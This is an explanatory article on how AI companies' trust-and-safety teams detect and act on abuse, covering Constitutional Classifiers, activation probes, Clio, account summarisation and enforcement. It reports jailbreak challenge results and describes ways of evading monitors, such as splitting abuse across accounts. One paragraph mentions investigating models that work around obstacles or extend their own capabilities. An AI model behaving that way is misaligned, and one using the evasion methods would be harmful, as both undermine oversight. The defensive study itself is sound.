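# Trust-and-safety teams at AI companies: account enforcement, abuse monitoring and threat reporting

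## What does a trust-and-safety team at an AI company do, and who works in it?

A trust-and-safety team sets rules for the use of a company's product, detects violations and acts on them. Social networks, marketplaces and video sites built these teams first, to deal with harassment, fraud, propaganda and images of child abuse. Companies that develop large AI models now have them too, because people use chatbots and coding assistants for many of the same schemes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its department Safeguards. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the Intelligence and Investigations team looks into abuse.

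Job advertisements give the closest view of an ordinary week. Going by OpenAI's advertisement for a *Technical Abuse Investigator*, an investigator spends much of the week writing database queries and short programs to find suspicious accounts in large datasets, and less of it reading individual reports. When a lead holds up, the investigator writes a brief for colleagues in law, policy, security and engineering, and turns methods that worked into templates for other investigators to reuse. Investigators also take occasional turns as incident responder, sorting urgent cases quickly and briefing senior managers, and there is an on-call rota for nights and weekends. OpenAI warns applicants that some of the material is sexual or violent.

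Elsewhere in the department, policy writers test their rules against the model's actual answers, engineers adjust the software that looks for violations, and enforcement staff review the accounts it flags.

The vocabulary comes partly from the platforms and partly from computer security. A *usage policy* is the published rules on what people may and may not do with a model. *Misuse* is harmful use of a model by a person, such as a scammer using it to write love letters to victims. *Misalignment* means that the model itself pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. A *classifier* is a model that labels a prompt, an answer or an account as likely or unlikely to break a rule. *Account enforcement* covers the warnings, limits, suspensions and bans a company applies to users or customers. *Threat intelligence* is the investigation of organised or skilled abusers,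 their methods and their identities. A *threat actor* is the person or group that such an investigation identifies as responsible for hostile activity.

Trust-and-safety teams deal chiefly with misuse, while researchers handle most of the work on misalignment. This division has become less clear as models do longer stretches of work on their own. OpenAI's investigators usually look into people's activity, but the company has also sought one to investigate models. The job, *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, is to find cases where a model shows unusual persistence, works around obstacles or extends its own capabilities, and to distinguish these from the normal execution of a task. The work suits an investigator because, when a model has done something harmful over many steps, it isn't always immediately clear from the log whether a user wanted it or the model did it on its own.

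### The parts of the function

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) gives a good account of how the parts of a trust-and-safety team fit together. It described the company's Safeguards team as combining specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Their work falls roughly into policy, detection engineering, enforcement operations and investigations.

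Policy staff write and revise the usage policy. They decide where a rule should fall by considering five dimensions of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy), as well as the likelihood and possible scale of misuse. Anthropic uses this approach to think a problem through, not to assign a formal grade. The staff also bring in outside experts on subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health, test the model with difficult prompts and check its answers against the policy. During the 2024 US election they did this with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, to learn when Claude might give out-of-date information. Anthropic then added a banner that pointed people with questions about voting to an authoritative site. Nobody was abusing the model in that case, and a fair amount of policy work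 similarly involves protecting honest users from poor answers.

Anthropic divides these subjects among teams because there are so many. Its job advertisement *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* describes a manager who would oversee the people working on radicalisation, child safety, user well-being and harmful manipulation, among other things. An older advertisement, *Trust and Safety Responsible Deployment Policy Lead*, dates from when the department was still called Trust & Safety. It is for someone to write rules for high-risk sectors such as healthcare and finance, and guidelines for outside developers who build on the model.

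Detection engineers turn the rules into software. Anthropic's classifiers are mostly Claude models with special instructions or extra training, and several can monitor one conversation at once, each for a different kind of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, without using too much computing power or producing too many false positives, which are innocent uses that the company flags or punishes. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* lists the engineers' department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", with the old name in brackets.

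Some of this engineering happens before a product is released. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the testers concluded that it could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, the company built new detection methods and a switch to turn the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Enforcement begins once software or a person finds a probable violation. The mildest measure leaves the account alone and changes how the model answers. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation, for example when a user seems to be producing spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. Anthropic may also warn users who show a pattern of violations and, in severe cases, close their accounts. Enforcement also includes preventing people from opening fraudulent accounts.

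Investigators handle cases that routine systems miss. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides their work into six steps. A case starts with a signal from detection tools, the enforcement team, an outside partner or public sources. Investigators then examine the activity to work out what the actor was doing and how. If the evidence allows, they judge who is behind it, a step called attribution. They ban the accounts, share what they learned with the people who maintain the classifiers and policy, and, where relevant, inform governments, other companies and the public. The duties in Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* also include looking outside the company's own records, through open-source research and monitoring of dark-web forums.

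This last group is small relative to the traffic it monitors, but it produces most of what outsiders get to read, which skews the public picture. Anthropic cautions in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the cases it describes "aren't typical misuse". It chose them as the most notable and novel from eight months, across seven areas that include hacking, influence operations (covert efforts to shape opinion), biological misuse and the unauthorised copying of models. Most trust-and-safety decisions concern far more mundane accounts than the ones in such reports.

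### The equivalents at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team does the same work as Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, and supplies evidence to the colleagues who write model policies and build protections. It includes a smaller group, Strategic Intelligence & Analysis. According to OpenAI's *Technical Intelligence Analyst*, this group monitors and forecasts abuse and geopolitical risk, so it studies trends more than individual offenders.

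At Google, hostile users are tracked by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which studies all kinds of hackers. The May 2026 edition of its regular AI publication, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, combines what Google learns from Gemini, its own model, with evidence from Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Another edition, on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools. Another part of Google improves the safeguards. In one case that Google described, the company disabled a hostile actor's assets, and Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, then used the findings to strengthen both the classifiers and the model.

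Microsoft's nearest counterpart is Microsoft Threat Intelligence. In July 2026 it published a report on a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic cited that report when it described a suspected Russian espionage group that had used the same method and had also used Claude. Microsoft has also worked with OpenAI on what OpenAI calls a joint disclosure of abuse by state actors.

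Google and Microsoft run email and cloud services, and their security staff were tracking criminal and state-backed groups long before anyone misused a chatbot. A suspicious Gemini or Copilot account may therefore belong to a group they already know. OpenAI and Anthropic had to build their teams from scratch and hire people with experience in this work. They see mainly activity on their own products, so they depend more on information from others.

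### Where the staff came from

Dave Willner learned trust-and-safety work at Facebook, where he started in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords. He joined the company's original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that maintains them, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He left in 2013, advised several start-ups, and from 2015 to 2021 worked at Airbnb, where he built the team responsible for community policy. He then consulted for OpenAI before serving as its first Head of Trust and Safety from February 2022 until July 2023. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* reported that he left because the growing demands of the job were hard on his family. He later co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model that classifies content according to rules (Berkman Klein Center's *Dave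 Willner*).

Ben Nimmo came from the study of propaganda. In 2014 he was tracking influence operations around elections, which he told TIME meant scrolling through Twitter for hours. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and then became the first director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks. After that he led global threat intelligence at Meta. He joined OpenAI in February 2024 and is now Principal Investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team. By that June he was briefing national security officials in Washington on foreign use of ChatGPT. According to the Sun Journal, he was surprised to find that they had printed out his report and marked it up with tabs.

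Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, has a background in security and consumer protection. As a strategic threat intelligence manager at Google, he designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. He then built the trust-and-safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, with teams for investigations, data science, operations and policy. His RSA Conference speaker biography, *Jacob Klein*, lists these posts without dates. His team at Anthropic also attacks the company's own protections to find ways around them before others find them.

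Others followed similar routes. Colleen Mearn, who runs enforcement and operations in Anthropic's Safeguards department, led YouTube's policy and enforcement on dangerous content and medical misinformation and later ran trust-and-safety operations at the audio app Clubhouse, according to *Colleen Reding Mearn* (McCourt School of Public Policy). Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of user well-being policy, led mental health policy at TikTok and has a master's degree in clinical psychology, according to *Ryn Linthicum* (ASU+GSV Summit).

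These are managers and public representatives with biographies on conference websites, and the staff below them may have different backgrounds. Job advertisements list a wider range of experience. OpenAI wants its technical investigators to know at least two fields from a list that includes terrorism, fraud, child exploitation, data science, encryption and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). For its analysts, experience in trust and safety is only one of several acceptable backgrounds. Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang, who works on threat actors in China, came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, according to OpenAI. The platforms clearly supplied much of the leadership, but it is harder to say how many of the other staff came from them.

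### What carried over from the platforms, and what changed

Much of the trust-and-safety work at an AI company resembles the work at a social network. Subject specialists maintain written rules, and people review queues of flagged material, although models now do some of the work. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to help write content policy and make moderation decisions, partly so that human moderators see less abusive material. Users who lose an account can appeal, as they can on Facebook or YouTube.

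AI companies have adopted image matching almost unchanged. A company computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each picture a user uploads and compares it with a database of hashes of known child abuse images. Anthropic does this on the products it runs itself. OpenAI explained in *Our approach to AI safety* that it uses Safer, a tool from the non-profit Thorn, and reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The method recognises only pictures that have already been catalogued, so it cannot detect the new ones that image generators make.

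The takedown report also comes from social networks, which for years had published accounts of the fake networks they removed. When OpenAI began publishing such reports, it said in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that it was doing so "as other tech companies do" and credited earlier reporting by the platforms and independent researchers with making its investigations possible. Researchers of influence operations often sort their findings under actor, behaviour and content, a scheme that OpenAI associates with Graphika, Nimmo's former employer. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) adapts this scheme, keeping actor and behaviour but replacing content with "completions", the technical word for what a model writes in response to a prompt.

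A social network carries what its users have made, whereas an AI company's product writes the text or code itself. Moderators at a social network can take a post down or leave it up, but they have little say in how it was written. An AI company can alter an answer as it forms or train the next model to refuse. At Anthropic, the safeguards staff discuss with the training teams how Claude should behave. They have also worked with ThroughLine, a company that specialises in online crisis support, on how the model should respond to people who talk about harming themselves. The aim was a more careful answer, since a flat refusal could leave such a person worse off.

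The second change is that an AI company gets very few user reports, which large platforms rely on for leads. Readers of a public post can report it, but a chatbot conversation is read only by the user, who is unlikely to report their own misuse. The company's own software has to find most of the abuse, or outsiders have to notice the results. OpenAI learned of two of the hacking groups in its October 2024 report through tips. One, a suspected Chinese group, had been sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees, and the tip came from another organisation's security team.

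Privacy makes this work harder. Users expect their chats to be private, much as they do with email. For some business customers, the company keeps no chat records to search. However, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention from businesses that want its most capable models.

It is also harder to tell what a request is for. A finished post in a network of fake accounts has a visible audience and message. A request to translate a paragraph, fix code or set up a website has neither, and could come from a small business or a fraud ring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in this grey zone, where only the context separates abuse from ordinary work. Judging one item at a time, as moderators tend to do, does not help much here,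 so the team has to assess an account, or a group of accounts, over weeks.

An AI company can spot an operation before its output reaches the public. OpenAI found in 2024 that threat actors mostly used its models in the middle of an operation, after they had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they had put out finished posts or malware. Internet and email providers see the earlier stage, and social networks see the later one. For instance, one network used ChatGPT to write biographies for its fake accounts, which no social platform could have seen until the accounts appeared. Once the text leaves the chat window, the AI company can search the public internet for it but has no access to the records of the platform where it ends up.

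An Iranian operation from August 2024 shows how companies can learn more by combining what each of them sees. Microsoft exposed a set of websites and attributed them to a group it tracks as STORM-2035. OpenAI used that report to search its own records, found and banned related ChatGPT accounts, and saw that the same people were also writing posts for X and Instagram. It shared this with other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

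AI companies have since come to see more of the attack itself in hacking cases, as well as the preparation. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, the models carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, so the company's records cover some of the live intrusion as well as the planning. With propaganda and fraud, AI companies still mostly see only the preparation, because the harm happens when people are deceived on other companies' platforms.

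### When OpenAI vetted customers by hand

Almost anyone can now sign up, and the company looks for abuse afterwards, but the rules used to be much stricter. In June 2020 OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, its language model at the time, through an API, which lets outside developers send text to the model and use its answers in their own products. OpenAI chose an API over a public release partly because it could then cut off a customer's access, which it couldn't do once people had downloaded the model. Access began as a private test, and OpenAI had to review each application before it went live.

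The reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how risky it was, who the end users were and what the developer planned to do about misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was, and worried most about products that let anybody generate unlimited text from any prompt. A developer could make approval more likely by keeping a person in the loop, restricting who could use the product, filtering the output or limiting its length. OpenAI promised on the request form to respond within about two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, in its words, "a turndown".

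This suited a small number of customers. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, saying its progress on safeguards had made this possible. It could still review an application before launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021).

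Experience had meanwhile contradicted some of the assumptions behind the reviews. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors who wanted GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A trial with longer texts showed that the cap made little difference to the number of violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying a misleading story might be the greater danger. OpenAI learned these things by watching what people did, and a reviewer could hardly have discovered them from an application form.

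OpenAI dropped the review in March 2023, during Willner's time there. It wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that the change was "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring". OpenAI gave a second reason, reported in TechPlugged's *OpenAI will allow developers to include ChatGPT into their applications*: it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications anyway. That approval rate makes the reviews look like a lot of work for what they caught, though they may also have discouraged the worst ideas or improved the middling ones. ChatGPT, which had opened to the public a few months earlier, had no application to vet. Its users typed straight into the model, so OpenAI could look for abuse only in what they typed.

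## How is abuse found among millions of conversations?

AI companies use several detection methods because each works on a different kind of evidence. Some check a single picture or answer in real time, while others compare an account's activity over weeks. Anthropic has published detailed tests of several methods, though it tested its own systems.

### Image matching

The simplest check, which AI companies adopted from online platforms, compares images with a catalogue of known child abuse images. A match is strong evidence in itself because the image has already been identified and nobody has to guess what the user meant by it.

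The check misses new pictures. It also doesn't examine text, so it can't detect someone who asks for written abuse material. Anthropic runs it on first-party products, which seems to leave out pictures that reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's description of the check gives no miss rate, which would be hard to work out because nobody knows how many uncatalogued images people upload.

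### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier's label is based on a score, and the company chooses how high that score must be before the software acts. Lowering this threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent people.

Abuse classifiers can make odd mistakes. To find them, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio* (2024), had a model rate a sample of Claude conversations for how worrying they were, grouped the conversations by topic, and looked for topics where the ratings and the classifiers' flags disagreed. The classifiers of the time often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and the usage policy bans tracking people. They also flagged harmless programming questions about networks and security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit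 text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. These results are old, but they show the kind of error to expect from software that classifies a text by what it resembles.

Anthropic's best-documented classifiers guard against a much narrower danger, the use of Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built their defence from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but not how to acquire restricted chemicals.

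A language model wrote sample questions and answers for each category. The researchers then used models to translate the samples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same request in many forms. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, and the system cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

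The published results come from different versions of the system and are easy to confuse. The researchers first built a prototype and invited 405 people to break it, and they estimate that 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

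A later version was practical to run. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. But people had spent the thousands of hours trying to break the prototype, not this version, so the paper does not show that one system had both the low refusal rate and the resistance to determined people.

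According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people in a public challenge that year got past the company's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four got through all eight. Those four needed an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers in its products were smaller and set to refuse less, so they might be easier to beat.

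All of these classifiers have to work quickly because a user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers after the answer has been sent, when speed matters less. These run too late to stop the answer, but they can reveal that somebody has found a jailbreak.

### Probes and the 2026 system

As a model processes each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion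 for even a small separate classifier.

Training a probe to detect harm partway through an answer is difficult because the training labels apply to whole conversations, and harmful conversations often begin innocently. A probe trained to treat every word of such a conversation as harmful would flag innocent openings. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one strange word wouldn't trigger a flag.

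In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe was almost as good at stopping jailbreaks as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. A probe is also tied to the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company can't simply reuse it in the next release.

The finished system runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together. The 2025 classifiers had checked them separately, and testers had found ways to get answers that looked harmless when read without the question. For suspicious exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic,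 and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which a fast filter checks whether a conversation is about biology before a classifier that uses more compute examines it.

The researchers compared four designs. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer.

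| Design | Computing cost (2025-style design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

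The saving in computation is large and convincing. The improvement in refusals is less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one. The final design is more secure than the 2025 design, but the difference between one vulnerability and two or five is too small to rank the newer designs. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

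### Why most flags are wrong

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong nearly every time it flags something if what it looks for is rare. The numbers below are invented to show how.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model each day and 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful conversations. A classifier that catches 95% of them finds 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations, it produces about 100,000 false flags, so under 1% of its roughly 101,000 flags are correct.

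A second classifier can then examine only the flagged conversations. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 855 true flags and about 1,000 false ones remain, so 46% are right. It also wrongly discards 95 harmful conversations, but staff might manage to read the remaining 1,855 conversations a day instead of an impossible 101,000.

If the company measured the second classifier's 1% error rate on ordinary traffic, this improvement depends on the two classifiers making their mistakes independently, which they probably don't. If one classifier wrongly flags a Dungeons & Dragons character sheet as a threat, the other may well do the same, particularly if both were trained on the same examples. If the second classifier kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, 10,000 false flags would remain alongside the same 855 true ones, and only 8% of the flags would be right.

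One reason to combine a probe with an ordinary classifier is that they may share fewer errors than two classifiers would. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier still made some of the same errors, but their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more jailbreaks.

The accuracy of the flags depends as much on how rare the harm is as on how good the software is. If a harm occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, as some kind of spam perhaps does, about 49% of the same first classifier's flags would be right without a second stage. Flags for the worst harms are the least reliable because those harms are the rarest.

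Banning people automatically on flags like these would be reckless. Even at 46%, the company in the example would punish users for about 1,000 innocent conversations a day. Software can refuse a single answer on its own, because a user who is refused by mistake can rephrase the question and carry on. A ban needs more evidence, from a human reviewer or from the rest of the account's activity. Counting flags isn't enough, because someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons every week will collect a lot of them.

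### Abuse that only shows across an account

Some serious abuse contains no single conversation that a classifier should flag. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a user who was collecting leaked passwords for security cameras to break into them. Much of the help this user sought from Claude was ordinary programming, such as making a tool easier to maintain or improving its search features. In another case, a group posing as recruiters asked Claude to rewrite their clumsy messages so they read as if a native English speaker had written them, which many honest people also ask for.

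Abuse can escape notice when it is spread over time or across accounts. A scheme that produces one slightly suspicious request a week may never cross a threshold, although 20 such requests together would look bad. Somebody may also divide a task among several accounts so that no single account reveals the purpose.

Account signals help analysts find abuse. Analysts compare an account with typical patterns of use and look for sudden spikes in activity. They can also look for accounts that share infrastructure, such as a network address or a means of payment, and so may belong to one operator. These signals work even when every prompt looks innocent, but they reveal little about users' intentions. A business that has just launched a product will also have a spike, and thousands of students may share a university's network. An abuser who keeps to normal volumes won't cause a spike.

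Stolen accounts are especially hard to detect because the intruder inherits a real customer's good record. A change in behaviour may be the only clue. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, cites account theft and misuse spread over many sessions and accounts as reasons why it is not enough to check each interaction and then discard it. Under the system it announces, software will analyse a rolling window of a business customer's traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer's own staff will receive the flags and can confirm misuse or clear false positives. The customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

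Account-level monitoring may suit weapons cases. Anthropic thinks a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, which would give the company many chances to notice. It concedes that its protection is weaker where a little help would be enough.

### Clio: grouping conversations by topic

The methods described so far depend on someone having an idea of what to look for. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns that nobody had predicted. Tamkin and colleagues described it in December 2024, and its test results reflect the models of that time. Anthropic still listed it among its monitoring tools in August 2025.

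Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A model extracts a few attributes from each one, such as the language, the number of turns and a short summary of what the user wanted. The model is told to leave private details out of the summary. Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the conversations into groups, sometimes thousands of them. A model writes a title and description for each group from a sample of its summaries. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to narrow ones.

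A model processes every conversation in the sample, but the analyst sees topics instead of conversations. The researchers estimate the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

For general research, Clio drops groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. These protections may not be perfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from such summaries. Anthropic turns both protections off for safety work because investigators need to find small groups and trace them to accounts. It restricts those results to a few authorised employees, who may read flagged conversations.

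Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some of the subjects covered in a long conversation. The researchers also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and had Clio assign its groups to 20 broad categories. Clio was 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing.

On a similar set of harmful conversations, the figure fell to 84%. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the test material, because the model had been evasive when writing harmful examples and some categories overlapped. Still, 84% is the more relevant figure for finding abuse. Both tests were easier than discovering a new kind of abuse, because Clio was given the list of broad categories in advance. When Clio created its own categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions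 about geopolitics under a heading about complex topics and technology problems.

Clio found real abuse. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and found a coordinated network, which they banned. They also found a set of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a tool for operating computers and before the 2024 US election, when it wasn't sure exactly what misuse to expect.

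Clio relies on many similar conversations forming a group, so it can easily miss the most dangerous user on the system if that person plans something terrible in a single conversation. It also can't prove that a type of abuse is absent. Anthropic did not automatically ban people for being in a group, since some of them might be innocent.

### Hierarchical summarisation: reviewing one account in depth

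Hierarchical summarisation usually examines one user at a time, whereas Clio looks for patterns across many users. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed it for the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, and described it in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which fakes clicks to cheat advertisers.

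A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary covers what the user seemed to want and anything that happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, which the model uses to write a report on the whole account. The report describes the different kinds of use and any possible harm, and cites particular interactions as evidence. The model also assigns a level of harm so that staff know which reports to read first.

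A reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because a model could cite only the few examples that support its conclusion.

The model also has instructions to report obvious harm that isn't on its list. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, though staff had not specifically told it to look for them. The worst behaviour Anthropic found in ordinary use of the tool at that stage was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

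Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These ratings cover only the first step. The report on the whole account involves more interpretation, and Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that its quality is harder to measure. They say the reports were highly reliable in practice and that they compared the harm levels with human judgements, but they give no figures. Their review process also started from the reports, so it was better at catching false alarms than harmful accounts that the reports had made look harmless.

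A report on one account can still miss abuse that is spread over several. Staff can combine accounts they already suspect are linked, for example because they share infrastructure or appear in a group found by Clio. Even a perfect summary of those accounts would leave out any work done on another company's model.

### Tips and outside research

Some of the missing evidence is outside the company, so Anthropic compares its records with industry reports and public code repositories, and monitors social media, messaging services and hacker forums. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and to look for leaked keys that would let someone use a customer's account. A leaked key is particularly dangerous if it belongs to a vetted organisation that Anthropic exempts from its weapons classifiers. Anthropic offers bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting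 universal weapons-related jailbreaks, which gives people who find them a reason to tell the company first.

Outside information can show whether a conversation was abusive when the chat records don't make it clear. A request to write a web page may look harmless until another company reports that the page is stealing passwords. Outside information can also lead investigators to accounts that no classifier flagged, as reports from Microsoft and others did for OpenAI in 2024.

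Tips are also biased, however, because they concern abuse that someone has already noticed, often because it reached a victim or the people behind it were careless. A private scheme that leaves no public traces produces no tips, so investigators have to combine tips with all their other sources of evidence. Anthropic credits both automated safeguards and its investigators with finding 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

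## What happens to a flagged account, and how often is the decision wrong?

Instead of banning a flagged account, the company can change or withhold a single answer, take away a feature, or ask for identity documents.

### From a changed answer to a closed account

When Anthropic steers an answer by adding instructions mid-conversation, the user may not notice. A company can also pass a request to a weaker model, whose answer is less likely to be dangerous.

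Blocking is more obvious, at least in a chat window. When a request comes through an API, the refusal goes to another company's software, whose developers may mistake it for a technical fault unless the reply includes a reason.

A warning gives careless users a chance to stop, but it also alerts determined abusers that the company has noticed them, which is a problem if investigators are still looking for their other accounts. The company can also switch off a single risky feature, as Anthropic prepared to do with Claude's computer-use tool.

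Identity checks link an account to a person or a registered business. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government-issued document before they could use certain advanced models. Such a check makes it harder to open dozens of accounts, and it may help an honest customer whose account looks suspicious. But it doesn't show what the customer intends to do with the model, and an abuser may borrow or steal someone else's document. It also shuts out honest people who have no accepted document or don't want to hand one over. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that its customer verification varies depending on how people access its models, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

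A suspension withdraws access for a time, while a ban ends it. Anthropic itself reviews appeals against its bans.

### One person, a company or a reseller

A ban on a consumer account usually affects one person, who agreed to the consumer terms and whose behaviour is at issue. A ban on a business account can cut off hundreds of employees because one of them broke the rules. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, the school or district is the customer, and both it and its users must follow the usage policy. If a pupil misuses Claude, closing the school's account would punish everyone else there. It makes more sense to tell the school and let it deal with the pupil, much as Anthropic now plans to send some flags to its business customers' staff.

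When a developer builds a product on one of Anthropic's models, all of the product's requests arrive through the developer's account, so Anthropic may see a violation without knowing which of several thousand users was responsible. It can ask the developer to identify that person, but if the developer can't or won't, banning the account takes the product away from everyone who uses it.

Unauthorised resellers sell access to Claude, sometimes to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. These accounts break the rules even if the buyers only want help with homework. The Russian trade publication Sostav, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported in *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* that many Russian account holders lost access in a wave of blocks in October 2026.

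Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nearly half of its revenue passes through these marketplaces, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic may know less about those customers than about people who sign up on its own website.

### The dispute over silent downgrades

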